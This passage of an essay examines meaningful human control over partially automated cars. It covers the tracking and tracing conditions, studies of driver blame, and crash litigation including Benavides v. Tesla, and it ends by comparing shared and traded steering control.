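Calvert and colleagues are also not quite consistent about the drivers. In their summary table, they mark tracking as failed for the driver, but in the text they say the cars might "in some sense" have satisfied it. Both can be true, because a driver has more than one reason at a time and the car may track only some of them.

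### Near and distant reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio devised a scale for sorting these reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) presents the scale among the results of a Delft project that tried to turn the two conditions into practical tools between 2017 and 2021.

The scale orders reasons by how closely they influence what the car does. Intentions, such as steering right or braking now, are the nearest. Plans, such as getting home safely, are further away, and social norms and laws, which usually belong to people outside the car, are further still. Distant reasons tend to be more complex, and they take effect through nearer ones. For example, a driver who plans to get home has to make a long series of turns.

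At Williston, the driver wanted the car to steer for him, and it did. It would also have slowed if he had pressed the brake. In that sense the car tracked his near reasons. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car neither detected the lorry nor made up for his failure to watch for it.

More automation can sometimes give people more control. When a car detects that its driver is not responding and brings itself safely to a stop, it temporarily takes over the driving, but this serves her plan to get home.

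To illustrate how a designer might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule: the car follows the nearest reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. When the driver of the Tesla in Katy floored the accelerator in a residential street, the car sped up. Under the rule, it would have overridden the pedal, because neither the law nor, presumably, the driver's own plans called for 70 mph there.

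But a car that can overrule its driver may do so wrongly, for instance when she accelerates hard to avoid a lorry. Other rules would leave more to the driver. The scale helps designers see which reasons conflict, but it does not determine which rule is right, so designers or legislators still have to choose.

### Scoring the people involved

Calvert and others on the Delft project also developed a table for judging how far a system meets the tracing condition. Assessors score each person or system involved out of five on each of four aspects: operational control, human involvement, the ability to understand and use the system, and awareness of moral responsibility for it.

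The calculation has two steps. For each aspect, the assessors take the highest score that any human achieves. They then work down the list and carry forward the lowest score so far, so that a strong result on a later aspect cannot make up for a weak one earlier. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report these results for a car that either a human or its automation can drive:

| Aspect | Score carried forward |
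|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 |
| Human involvement | 4 |
| Understanding and ability to use the system | 2 |
| Awareness of moral responsibility | 2 |

The final score is 2 out of 5. Somebody or something was clearly operating the car, and people were involved, but nobody understood it well enough.

As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, however, the method can miss the failure that Calvert and colleagues found in the three crashes. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for awareness of responsibility, while a driver scores 1 and 5. The method takes the highest score for each aspect and then the lowest of those, so the final score is 5 if the first two aspects also score 5, even though neither person has both qualities. Reversing the two steps would correct this. The engineer and the driver each have a lowest score of 1, so the final score would be 1.

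The scores are also subjective. They make it easier to compare two designs, but two assessors might disagree about whether an owner who has watched a ten-minute video should get a 2 or a 4 for understanding.

The project also tried to express the conditions as equations, for a highly automated car learning to overtake a cyclist, but could do so for only some of the relationships. Others, such as how a society's values influence how much risk people accept, had to remain as words and arrows in a diagram.

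#### Four properties for designers

In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that designers of AI systems in general could aim for. The right-hand column applies them to a partially automated car.

| Property | What it could mean for the car |
|---|---|
| Designers define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them | Hands-free driving is unavailable in roadworks if the car cannot protect the people working there |
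| People and machine have suitable and compatible pictures of each other and of the situation | The driver knows that the car will not slow for a stopped vehicle, and the car can tell whether she is watching |
| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | Nobody expects the driver to avoid a hazard that gives her half a second |
| Clear links connect what the machine does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Records show who decided on the 65 mph cut-off, and that person knew what might follow |

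These are easier to design for than the original conditions, because a team can examine what each one describes before the car goes on sale. The second is probably the hardest to achieve in a Level 2 car. Even after classroom training, some of the Volvo drivers expected their car to brake.

### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Most of this work is theoretical, and much of it comes from one group of researchers at Delft. Delft researchers have also done some empirical work, analysing interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving.

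In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) asked whether drivers feel safe when the car tracks their reasons. They had 103 video-call interviews with volunteers recruited through social media, of which 99 were good enough to use. A program searched the transcripts for places where a driver mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lane or keeping lane within about 20 words of a term such as "safe", "relax" or "trust". The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table adds up their counts for the four tasks.

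| What the driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

These are counts of passages, not people, and one passage may appear in two rows because "comfort" was a search term for both safety and trust. Even so, drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car had done what they wanted. In 13 of the 54 passages where they felt safe, however, the car had done something other than what they wanted.

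The drivers gave two kinds of reasons for feeling safe anyway, one much more reassuring than the other. Some were ready to correct the car. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked for no reason, and another braked when it was slow to stop for a sign. If the system includes the driver, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it does, the system arguably did track in those cases, because the driver supplied the response that the car had not. The researchers counted them as failures because they looked only at the car.

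Other drivers assumed that the car knew better. One felt safe even though the car used its indicators differently from most people, and called it the better driver. Another had doubted its lane choices but had seen them turn out well too often to think it was a coincidence. This sounds like the over-reliance described earlier, so feeling safe is poor evidence that a driver has control.

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) is a later analysis of both conditions, apparently based on the same 103 interviews. It found that tracking fell short because of technical limitations, bad weather and poor infrastructure, and because good technical performance did not always satisfy users. Tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety rules, how confident they were, and whether they were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

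Volunteers for Tesla's test programme are probably keener and better informed than most owners, so ordinary drivers may understand their cars less well. Interviews with users also cover only half of the tracing condition. Researchers would have to ask Tesla's engineers and managers whether anyone at the company both understood the system and accepted responsibility for it.

### Objections

#### The conditions are too vague

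Much depends on how people interpret words such as "relevant" and "sufficient". The tracking condition doesn't give engineers a number for how certain the software must be before it brakes, and lawyers have no rule for how much a driver must understand.

In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the vagueness of "meaningful human control" as a "constructive ambiguity" that may help governments with different positions reach agreement. They also argue that the phrase moves the debate from the difficult question of where automation ends and autonomy begins to what kinds and levels of control people ought to have. The second point applies well to cars, where whether a system counts as Level 2 or Level 3 matters less than whether somebody can prevent the crash.

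Ambiguity that helps diplomats is less useful to safety engineers. The Delft researchers reply that the theory is a philosophy of control rather than an operational theory, and that its application has to depend on context. They add that it does not aim to settle how much control makes someone responsible. That is reasonable, but it means the conditions cannot serve as a pass-or-fail test. They are more useful for identifying a particular fault, such as a limit that the carmaker knows about and drivers don't.

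#### Nobody has settled whose reasons count

Calvert and colleagues illustrate the tracking condition with a driver in a hurry who decides to ignore a stop sign. They hope an automated car would stop anyway. But if the car need not follow what its driver actually wants, somebody has to decide which desires it should follow.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that they deliberately left open which reasons are relevant, because this is a moral and political question on which people who accept the theory can still disagree. For cars, they suggest that all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions between road users should count, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

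*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes motivating reasons, which move people, from normative reasons, which ought to count. It argues that the condition must concern normative reasons, and that a design that tracks the wrong kind is morally problematic. On that reading, the hurried driver's wish is not a problem for the condition, because being late does not justify ignoring a stop sign.

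This solution raises a problem for anyone who accepts a moral theory on which normative reasons are the same for everyone, as they are in many versions of consequentialism. If preventing a death is equally a reason for the driver, the engineer and a passer-by, a car that responds to that reason is not responding to any one of them in particular. Tracking then cannot help identify who is responsible, which is part of what its supporters want it to do. They would have to reject those theories or give tracking a smaller role.

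Reasons do not always single out one right choice, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* presents this as a critical gap in the framework. Ford's choice between missing stopped cars and braking for no reason may be an example, because two sensible engineers could set the threshold differently. A car could then respond to all the relevant reasons and still behave in a way that many people would reject.

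#### A car could pass with no driver in control

Neither condition requires a human to operate the car. A fully automated car could satisfy both if it responded well to the reasons of its passengers and of society, and if a designer understood it and accepted responsibility. Calvert and colleagues make this point, and suggest that the designer might be the person with meaningful control at Levels 4 and 5. A critic might object that this stretches the word "control" to include a designer who is asleep at home while the car drives.

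Supporters accept this consequence and see it as an advantage. If control required hands on the wheel, every step in automation would reduce it, but they think a well-designed system can increase both automation and control. Similarly, a dam's engineers control a flood that arrives long after they have left, provided they foresaw it and built for it.

The reply works only if designers can foresee what the car will do. It also does not help the maker of a Level 2 car, whose design depends on somebody intervening within seconds. The engineer who chose the cut-off cannot do that, and the driver often cannot either.

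#### Safety may matter more

Suppose a car killed half as many people as human drivers do, but nobody met the tracing condition. Most people would probably rather share the road with that car than with a more dangerous one whose designer was ready to take the blame. One could conclude that control is valuable only as a means to safety, and that a regulator should measure deaths directly.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat safety and human responsibility as separate values, but think that responsibility supports safety. They argue that when responsibility is unclear, the people who could prevent an accident may lack the ability or the motivation to do so. They also expect victims to become resentful, and the public to distrust the technology, if nobody answers for the harm. The argument about motivation is plausible, but the link between better responsibility mechanisms and road safety is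 still an assumption, and they list it as a subject for future research.

Calvert and colleagues mention an even more basic doubt about whether humans need to be responsible for machines at all. They answer that the world does not currently work without such responsibility, least of all on roads where many people and vehicles interact. This answer describes present practice but does not justify it.

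In partially automated cars, safety and control seldom conflict, because a driver who cannot intervene in time makes the car both less safe and less controlled. They would conflict in a car that drove more safely alone than with a person able to override it. Removing the pedals from such a car might save lives, but under the theory of meaningful human control, this would be acceptable only if someone else understood the car and was accountable for it.

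## Whether the driver can fairly be blamed

It is fair to blame a driver who reads her phone while the car steers, but not one who was watching the road and had only half a second to act. It is harder to judge drivers who gradually stopped watching because the car had driven well for months. American prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel over deaths in Tempe, Gardena and Philadelphia. In a 2025 civil case, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a death.

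### Whether she could have acted

The argument against blaming the driver has three steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for failing to act only if she was able to act.
2. When a partially automated car errs, its driver is often unable to act in time.
3. It is therefore often unfair to blame her for failing to act at that moment.

Few people deny that someone can be blamed for failing to act only if they were able to act. People don't blame a swimmer with a broken arm for failing to rescue a drowning stranger. But they disagree about what being able means. Carmakers rely on the fact that the driver always has a brake pedal within reach. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) use a stricter definition, under which a driver is able to intervene only if she has the competence, the skill and the opportunity, which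 includes enough time.

The second step is strictly true of only some crashes. Almost nobody could stop in time when a van changes lane at 75 mph and reveals a stopped car three seconds ahead. But the San Antonio driver had roughly nine and a half seconds, and 55 of the 76 drivers in the Volvo test-track experiment avoided the obstacle. For people who crash in situations like those, "unable" has to have the weaker meaning that people cannot watch a reliable machine closely enough, for long enough, to be ready when it fails.

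One could rightly object that the driver could have looked up at any given second, but drivers cannot avoid every lapse of attention by trying harder. Similarly, a good typist can avoid any particular mistake but cannot type for a year without making one.

People who steer by hand also have lapses, and courts hold them responsible when a lapse kills someone. The driver of a partially automated car has a better excuse only if the automation makes her lapses longer or more frequent, as the field trials suggest it does.

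Whichever meaning of "unable" one accepts, the conclusion covers only the moment of the crash. The driver may still have done something wrong earlier.

### The comparison with drunk driving

A drunk driver's responsibility traces back to her choice to drink. Similarly, the driver of a partially automated car chose to switch the system on, although the maker had told her to watch the road, and then she looked away. Tracing her responsibility to these earlier choices is the strongest reply to the argument from inability, because one can accept all three steps of that argument and still blame her.

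The reply works only if the driver was free to make a different choice earlier, could have foreseen at least roughly what might happen, and was wrong to choose as she did given that risk. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that the foresight condition fails more often than people assume, because the earlier choice often looked harmless at the time.

Drinking before driving meets all three conditions. Every adult knows that alcohol slows reactions, and the law forbids driving after drinking too much. By contrast, few owners of partially automated cars know that supervising a reliable machine wears down their attention, and months of uneventful driving make it seem that nothing is wrong. Switching the system on is also legal, and carmakers advertise it. If merely using it were wrong, the company that sold it for that use would share the blame.

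Every maker tells drivers not to look away, so the reply is much stronger against a driver who chose to look away than against one who only chose to use the system.

### Three drivers

A driver picks up her phone to answer a message, and eight seconds later her car hits a stopped lorry that had been visible all along. She may have had no time to brake by the end, but the comparison with drunk driving holds because she chose to pick up the phone, knew it was dangerous and could easily have left it alone.

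The automation gives the driver a partial excuse at most. It made the phone more tempting by keeping the car in its lane, and that is a reason to blame the maker too.

Her phone use may also have made no difference. If the lorry had come into view only two seconds before the crash, an attentive driver would have hit it too. She would then be to blame for taking a serious risk, but not for the death.

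Suppose a driver has her eyes on the road and her hands near the wheel when the van ahead changes lane, revealing a stopped car. She brakes after 1.5 seconds, which is quicker than average, and still hits the car. We could then blame her only for her earlier decisions to use the system and to travel at that speed with that gap. If she kept to the speed limit and left a normal gap, she did everything the maker asked of her, so it is unfair to blame her.

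She may still owe something to the person she hit. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), which is about fully autonomous cars, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that publicly blaming someone for causing a death through inattention is a kind of defamation if he never had a real chance to intervene. But they think users could fairly share the financial cost of crashes, because all of them impose a risk on others by using the cars. Compulsory insurance already works somewhat like this, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the attentive driver.

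The third driver has used her system for eight months. She watched closely in the first week. Since then her glances away have grown longer, though she never decided to stop supervising. On the day of the crash, she is thinking about dinner when the car fails to slow.

Courts usually blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel, because people feel sleepy before they fall asleep and can pull over. A driver who is becoming complacent gets no such warning, because complacency feels the same to her as justified confidence in a good car. She knew in the abstract that she had to watch, so she is not blameless, but she is much less to blame than the driver with the phone.

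A driver is more to blame if something told her that her attention was slipping. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the half-minute before the crash. After the first, he could no longer reasonably think that he was watching well enough. An alert helps a driver pay attention, but it also weakens her excuse if she crashes, and the car may keep a record of the alert.

### Too little blame, or blame in the wrong place

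If the attentive driver is innocent, someone else may be to blame, or nobody may be. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is to blame for what some machines do. With a traditional machine, the operator is responsible for using it badly and the maker for building it badly. Both judgments assume that somebody could predict and control what the machine would do. That may not be true of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, and if it isn't, nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

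In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that learning is only part of the problem, since complicated and opaque systems cause similar difficulties. They distinguished four gaps, which Calvert and colleagues summarise:

| Gap | What is missing | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can legitimately blame for a harm | An attentive driver could not have stopped, and no engineer could have foreseen the error |
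| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own conduct to each other | A driver cannot say why she waited for the car to brake |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens of what public agencies decided | A regulator cannot explain why it approved a system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness, ability and motivation to meet one's obligations | A design team regards inattention as the driver's problem |

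Partially automated cars probably produce fewer true culpability gaps, cases where no one can fairly be blamed for a harm, than one might expect. Ford's engineers chose the 65 mph cut-off for stopped vehicles and knew what it would do. Whether that choice was wrong is open to argument.

The responsibility gap is more plausible when software trained on recorded driving suddenly steers into the wrong lane, because its makers may be unable to explain the error even afterwards. But a company can foresee that such software will sometimes fail badly, even if it cannot predict how. If it relies on drivers to catch those failures, it can find out beforehand how often they will do so.

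The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the reputation of the system and the company behind it in the same way. When something goes wrong, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control over what happened.

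One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and early accounts of the accident emphasised their mistakes. The operators had formal control of the reactor, but the panel did not show them what they needed to know to exercise it.

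A responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed, may turn the driver into a moral crumple zone. People dislike having nobody to blame after a death, and the driver is the easiest person to blame because she was there and had promised to watch. She can also become a moral crumple zone when there is no gap, if a designer deserves some of the blame and escapes it.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone applies only when a driver's blame is out of proportion to their control, and a driver who was drunk or speeding had plenty of control over that.

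### How the public assigns blame

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people blame a driver less when she is less able to prevent a crash. They recruited 250 people with driving licences through an online research platform and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. The median age of the rest was 25. Each person read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose partially automated car has driven without trouble for a long time. The car meets a situation it does not recognise and asks her to take over immediately. She fails to do so, and the car crashes.

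The stories differed only in what Robyn was doing beforehand:

| | Deliberate distraction | Wandering mind |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Looks for a podcast on the car's screen | Thinks about what to have for dinner |
| Long | Reads news articles on the car's screen | Daydreams about holiday plans |

In the fifth story, Robyn was paying full attention. Participants rated how aware she was of the situation and how able she was to take control. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

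Participants understood that distraction made her less able to respond. Beckers and colleagues' regression implies that they rated a distracted Robyn about 46 points lower than an attentive one for awareness, and about 35 points lower for ability. (The published coefficient for awareness is −30.9, but the coding places the two groups 1.5 units apart.)

Robyn's reduced ability to act made almost no difference to how much participants blamed her. The estimated effect was close to zero, and even at the top of its 99% confidence interval, a 35-point loss of ability would have reduced her blame by only about 8 points. Participants also did not blame the manufacturer more when she was less able to act. The model's baseline responsibility ratings were 78 out of 100 for the driver, about 22 for the manufacturer and about 13 for the car.

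Participants blamed a distracted Robyn somewhat more than an attentive one, although the estimate was imprecise. Young (2022), in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, an article for the British Psychological Society, finds it puzzling that less able drivers got more blame. This is not very puzzling when the distraction was a podcast or news articles. Participants who thought that Robyn had chosen to make herself less able had no reason to excuse her, just as people do not excuse a drunk driver for her slow reactions. Many of them gave reasons of this kind, writing that she had chosen to use such a car, that she should have expected it to fail, or that she had instructions in the manual.

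Participants' blame is harder to defend in this way in the stories where Robyn's mind wanders. People do not choose to start daydreaming, yet participants blamed her about as much for it as for using the screen. This is the study's best evidence that the public judges such drivers too harshly. It is not conclusive, because participants may have thought she could have noticed she was daydreaming and stopped.

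Beckers and colleagues use the term "culpability gap" for the mismatch between Robyn's blame and her ability, where one person receives too much blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci used the same term for cases where nobody can legitimately be blamed.

The study's title says that drivers cannot reasonably avoid these crashes, but participants did not read that. The stories omitted how many seconds Robyn had, so readers of the fifth story could reasonably have supposed that an attentive driver had enough time and wasted it. The study also concerned a car that alerted the driver to take over. Participants might be more lenient after a silent failure, when the driver gets no alert.

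Other experiments suggest that people do take ability into account when the driver has no way to intervene. According to Beckers and colleagues, earlier studies found that people shift blame to the car or its maker if the car has no pedals, wheel or switch to override it. People seem to assume that a driver who can physically reach the brake can prevent the crash, and to make little allowance for how hard that would be.

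Participants might have blamed the driver less if they had known more. Few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and those who did gave the driver less blame. The researchers deliberately told participants nothing about the research on vigilance, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. Jurors in a lawsuit often hear days of expert evidence on these matters.

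### Criminal cases

The best-known prosecution followed a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the vehicle's operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

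The operator had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking and, a few months before the crash, had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A second person could have watched the road or told her to put the phone down. The operator was at fault, so she was not purely a moral crumple zone, but she was the only one to face a criminal charge for a failure her employer had contributed to.

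The other completed case is closer to ordinary driving. In December 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. This was thought to be the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold partial automation system. He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without disputing the charge, and in 2023 he received two years' probation.

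According to the Associated Press, a Tesla engineer testified at a preliminary hearing that sensors had detected the driver's hand on the wheel. The recorded data also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. He apparently satisfied the car's check without driving as the law required. A driver who knows that Autopilot may not stop for traffic lights has little excuse for running a red light at 74 mph, but one who has come to believe that the car is safe whenever it shows no sign of trouble is more like the lulled driver above.

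Both cases ended in pleas, so no jury decided how much the automation reduced either person's guilt. The light sentences may reflect some sympathy on that point, but judges give probation for many other reasons.

#### The Philadelphia prosecution

The driver in the 2024 Philadelphia crash faces charges including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and involuntary manslaughter. At a preliminary hearing, a judge let every charge proceed except tampering with evidence, according to FOX 29's *Dimple Patel, woman accused of driving drunk in hands-free mode, killing 2*. A state trooper testified that she had admitted drinking before she drove. A toxicologist put her blood alcohol at 0.15, in line with the NTSB's estimate. Her lawyer disputes the assumptions behind that figure. In March 2026 the case was still pending with no trial date, according to an Associated Press report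 in Newsday.

Her lawyer also pointed out that Pennsylvania law requires the drunk driving to have caused the deaths, as IMPO's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash* (2024) reports. This could matter, because even a sober driver might have failed to stop at her speed. But she also chose that speed, which could support a charge that does not depend on alcohol. On the evidence so far, this is a very clear case of blame resting on a driver's earlier choices, although she has not been convicted and the court has yet to test that evidence at trial.

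The hearing also showed that a court can easily misunderstand the driver's task. According to FOX 29, a police corporal testified that both hands must be on the wheel for the hands-free technology to work. That is true only while the driver is switching BlueCruise on. A jury that believed she had to hold the wheel throughout would treat taking her hands off it as an offence in itself, even though Ford designed the system to allow it.

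Prosecutors have practical reasons to charge drivers rather than companies. The law treats the person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car as its driver, and a phone record or blood test is fairly simple evidence against that person. To convict a company, prosecutors would have to show criminal fault in design decisions made by many people over many years. *The Future of Transportation*, a 2019 study of self-driving vehicles, states that the driver's legal responsibility has always been clear up to Level 2. That describes the criminal cases well, but in civil cases the maker can also be responsible.

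### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who then pursued claims against Tesla.

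Tesla had usually defended such cases by blaming the driver, and it had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the Benavides case the victim was, for the first time, a third party. This weakens the defence because Benavides, unlike a driver who sues over his own crash, had done nothing except stand by a parked car. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom largely rejected Tesla's argument and let a jury decide whether Autopilot was defective.

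In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* divides Tesla's share of the compensatory damages into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. Tesla does not share these with McGee. More than four-fifths of the $243 million therefore reflects the jury's view of Tesla's own conduct.

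Tesla says McGee alone was to blame. He was looking for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. When Tesla tried to have the verdict reversed, it argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

McGee resembles the driver with the phone, and the jury evidently agreed, since it assigned him two-thirds of the fault. But Tesla's argument holds only if blaming him means that nobody else is to blame, and moral blame does not have to add up to 100 percent as the shares in a verdict do. If one person leaves a loaded gun on a table and another fires it carelessly, each may be fully to blame for what they did.

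The plaintiffs argue that McGee was also misled. Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that they say the jury heard enough to conclude that he had a false idea of how safe Autopilot was. If so, the condition about foresight was only partly met. He knew he should not look away, but he may have thought the car would cope if he did, and Tesla would bear some responsibility for that belief.

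Tesla has taken the case to a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the lawyers' argument fits partial automation well because carmakers, unlike drivers, can redesign an attention check. The case was still before the court on 9 November 2026, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* described Tesla's latest filing.

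#### Settlements since the verdict

Tesla rejected an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Since losing that case, it has settled more readily. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reported at least four further Autopilot settlements by February 2026.

Tesla settled two more suits that summer. In June it settled one over a 2023 crash in Arizona in which a car using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian (Chen, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). That crash had prompted a federal defect investigation (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). At the end of August Tesla settled with a Californian family over a 2023 crash in which a car using Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and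 seriously injuring his passenger (Kang, *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

The Californian case would have been harder for the plaintiffs than Benavides, because the man who died was the driver. A jury would have had to decide how much he was to blame for his own death and whether Tesla's marketing had contributed to it. Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the settlement spared Tesla a trial over Elon Musk's claims about the system.

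Settlements are weak evidence of who was at fault. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing. Settlements also leave few other verdicts to compare with the Benavides jury's division of blame.

### The British Automated Vehicles Act

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely enough without anyone watching it. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and does not commit an offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or drives dangerously. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives.

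Her protection has limits. She must stay sober and otherwise fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, she has a set period to take control, after which she is responsible for the driving again.

Compensation is handled separately, under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured person does not first have to prove that the driver or an engineer was to blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin similarly separate payment from blame.

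None of this protects a Level 2 driver, because under the Act a car drives autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A Level 2 driver must do this monitoring, so her car fails the definition however well it drives. Beckers and colleagues cite the British proposals that led to the Act in support of a fairer division of blame, but those proposals would not have helped Robyn unless her car had been authorised to drive itself.

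There is a good reason for leaving Level 2 drivers out of any exemption from penalties. A Level 2 car is not designed to detect every hazard, and if its driver were legally free to ignore the ones it misses, nobody would have a duty to respond to them. The law would also permit drivers to stop paying attention in cars that need their supervision.

The result is still uncomfortable, because the law bases a driver's protection on her duties without considering how well people can perform them. A user-in-charge may read a book and gets a warning before she has to act, and the law protects her until the warning period ends. A Level 2 driver has to notice failures without any warning, yet the law holds her responsible from the first second.

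In British law, careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, so an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake and still hits a stopped car has a good defence. A driver whose attention has faded over eight months of supervising a car that hardly ever makes a mistake has a weaker one. Her case would depend on whether the court compared her with a careful person steering by hand, who would probably have been watching, or with a careful person who had supervised the same car for as long.

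## Designs that change the driver's task

Alerts and penalties don't change the driver's job, which people do badly however often they are warned or punished. Carmakers could change the job instead. The table shows who would have to act under each design if a van changed lane on a motorway and revealed a stopped car.

| Design | What the driver is doing | Who must deal with the stopped car | Main cost |
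|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | Steering along with the car | Driver, with some help from the car | Little rest for the driver |
| Limits on roads and speed | Supervising | Driver, with more time | Slower, or available in fewer places |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Reading, for example | Car | Expensive, and works in few conditions |
| Emergency assistance alone | Driving by hand | Driver, then the car if she fails | No relief from driving |
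| Full automation | Nothing | Car | Very hard to build |

### Steering together with the car

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the software's planned path while the driver also applies force to the wheel. The combined force steers the car. The driver can feel the software's steering through the wheel, and if the car heads towards an obstacle, she can resist without switching anything off.

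Tesla's Autopilot works more like traded control, in which either the car or the driver steers, and the driver takes over by turning the wheel firmly enough. Shared control has no such handover for drivers to trigger by accident, as they seem to have done in 111 of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded control in a simulator at Delft. Twenty-four people wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h (31 mph) and had no pedals, so they could only steer. On a two-lane rural road, they had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. Each participant drove one trial by hand, then four with shared control and four with traded control in random order. Each trial lasted about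 103 seconds.

In every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the car would have hit it if the participant had done nothing. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such errors and that they needed to intervene. Under traded control, a light push on the wheel gave the participant full control of the steering, and the software began to take it back once the participant had stopped pushing for more than a second.

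Participants did better with shared control on four of the eight measures for which the researchers had predicted a difference:

| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Longer by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Shorter by 0.35 |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Higher by 0.57 |
| Number of interventions | Lower by 1.37 |

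The other four measures, including the smoothness of the car's path, showed no clear difference. The results are in standard deviations rather than seconds, so they don't show how many metres a driver would gain.

The difference in reaction times may also overstate how much sooner people noticed the danger. Under shared control, the researchers counted a reaction as starting when the participant's force opposed the software's. Someone already gripping the wheel might resist a turn before seeing the motorcycle. That resistance still helps keep the car on course, but it does not show that the person noticed the danger. The advantage of shared control was much smaller when measured by time to collision, which does not depend on the definition of a reaction.

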